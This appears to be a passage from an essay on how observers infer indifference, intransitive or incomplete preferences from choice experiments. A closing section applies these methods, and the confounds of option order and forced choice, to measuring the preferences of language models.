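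Participants accepted both options from 16% of pairs, and more than one option from 54% of the menus of three and 71% of the menus of four. Requiring a single choice from each menu would have hidden these multiple choices. Gerasimou shows why this matters with an example in which three people choose between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If Basel and Cora must each name one option and both happen to name the playground, it wins the vote, although trees would be better for Anna and no worse for the others.

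Gerasimou measured consistency by counting the fewest of a participant's 50 choices that had to be discarded for a weak order to fit the rest. The median was 10.5. Only five participants needed no discards, but 100 needed 15 or fewer. None of 10,000 simulated random choosers needed fewer than 25. Gerasimou counts these 100 participants as approximate utility maximisers. The best-fitting preference contained at least one indifference for 83 of them, and the average across the 100 was 3.3 indifferences.

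A person with intransitive indifference could easily pass for one of these approximate maximisers. Suppose someone ranks the six options from best to worst but notices a difference only between options at least two places apart. They are indifferent between neighbours and always accept exactly the best options in the menu. The best-fitting weak order then divides the six options into three tied pairs:

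| | Indifferent pairs | Choices that fit | Choices to discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own preference | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Best-fitting weak order | 3 | 41 | 9 |

Gerasimou's method would classify the person as an approximate utility maximiser with three indifferences and nine mistakes, even though the person made no mistakes. The typical participant's figures are similar, but ordinary mistakes could also produce them. Because the menus include every pair, Bossert and colleagues' test for quasi-transitive preferences could distinguish the two explanations for a person who never makes mistakes. For real participants, the observer would have to compare how many choices each kind of preference leaves unexplained, and allow for quasi-transitive preferences being able to fit more patterns of choice.

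*Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) comes close to making this comparison. In its experiment, 282 people could accept several gift-card bundles from each menu. The paper compares utility maximisation with models in which people have incomplete preferences. In one of these models, people accept every maximal option. If the preference is transitive, this model makes the same predictions as one with a complete quasi-transitive preference, so comparing it with utility maximisation also tests whether indifference is transitive.

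### Deferring and randomising

An observer can also let people defer the decision. Someone who is indifferent between two options has no reason to defer, while someone who cannot compare them may want to. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues compare people who had to choose from every menu with people who could defer. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly because they sometimes hesitated, rather than because they chose inconsistently.

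For most of these people, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than utility maximisation did. In this model, people choose only if some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and defer otherwise. If the coffee drinker followed this model and could not compare *b* with the other cups, he would defer when offered {*a*, *b*} or {*b*, *c*}, but choose *a* from {*a*, *c*}. If he had to choose from every pair, he could look indifferent.

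These results support transitive strict preference but count against completeness. Incompleteness may not matter to an observer who only wants to predict forced choices, but it matters for welfare. A person who cannot compare two options may want more information or time, which would not help someone who finds them equally good.

There is also some evidence that forced choosers learned about their own preferences during the experiment, which narrowed the gap in consistency between the two groups. If so, the preference an observer infers may depend partly on how much practice the chooser has had.

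Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, among other economists, have documented that people sometimes choose differently when they face the same menu again, or ask for a coin toss. This behaviour may reflect indifference, but it could also arise because people make random errors, have changing tastes, like to hedge between risks, or are unable to compare the options.

In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Random variation in choice accounted for most of the behaviour, while hedging and incomplete preferences each played a small part, so randomising is a poor test for indecision. Deferral seems more informative, because someone whose choices vary randomly between two options has no obvious reason to choose neither.

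### Language models as choosers

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues ask whether a model's choices between described outcomes fit a single utility function or merely reflect opinions in its training data. They fit utilities to forced choices between pairs of outcomes and conclude that more capable models have more coherent preferences.

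Even if a ranking predicts forced choices between pairs well, indifference may not be transitive. Suppose there are 100 outcomes and four choosers, each of whom picks at random when indifferent between two outcomes. The table shows the share of each chooser's picks that a ranking of the outcomes would predict correctly, and how often the chooser's picks form a cycle when three outcomes are offered in pairs.

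| Chooser | Picks predicted | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the outcomes into five groups of 20 equally good ones | 90% | 0.9% |
| Cannot tell apart outcomes ten or fewer places apart | 90% | 1.4% |
| Prefers an outcome only if it is better by two unrelated standards | 75% | 12.5% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 25% |

The chooser who sorts options into five groups has a weak order, and the one who misses small differences has a semiorder, but a ranking predicts both choosers' picks equally well. A single utility fits the chooser who applies two standards much less well, although that chooser's preferences are also quasi-transitive. So if a single utility fits a more capable model better, the model may have become more consistent, or it may have come to rely on one standard instead of several.

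Asking the same question many times would help with both people and language models, and it is much easier with a language model. The researcher could then notice choice frequencies like the coffee drinker's, which softmax utilities cannot fit. The researcher could also check whether the triangle inequalities hold. If they do, that would be evidence against cyclical strict preferences.

The order of the options complicates both tests. A model with no preference might choose whichever option comes first. If the researcher presents each pair equally often in both orders, its choices will split evenly and look like a tie. But a model with a slight preference and a stronger tendency to choose the first option would produce the same split. A model that always chose the first option would seem indifferent between all outcomes, and equal utilities would fit its choices perfectly.

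Letting the model answer "equally good" would provide more direct evidence about indifference, provided it does not give that answer just because a comparison is difficult. Researchers could offer "cannot compare" as a separate answer for those cases. Even then, they would be relying on the model's stated preferences, whereas Tversky's and Gerasimou's participants knew that one of their choices would determine what they received.
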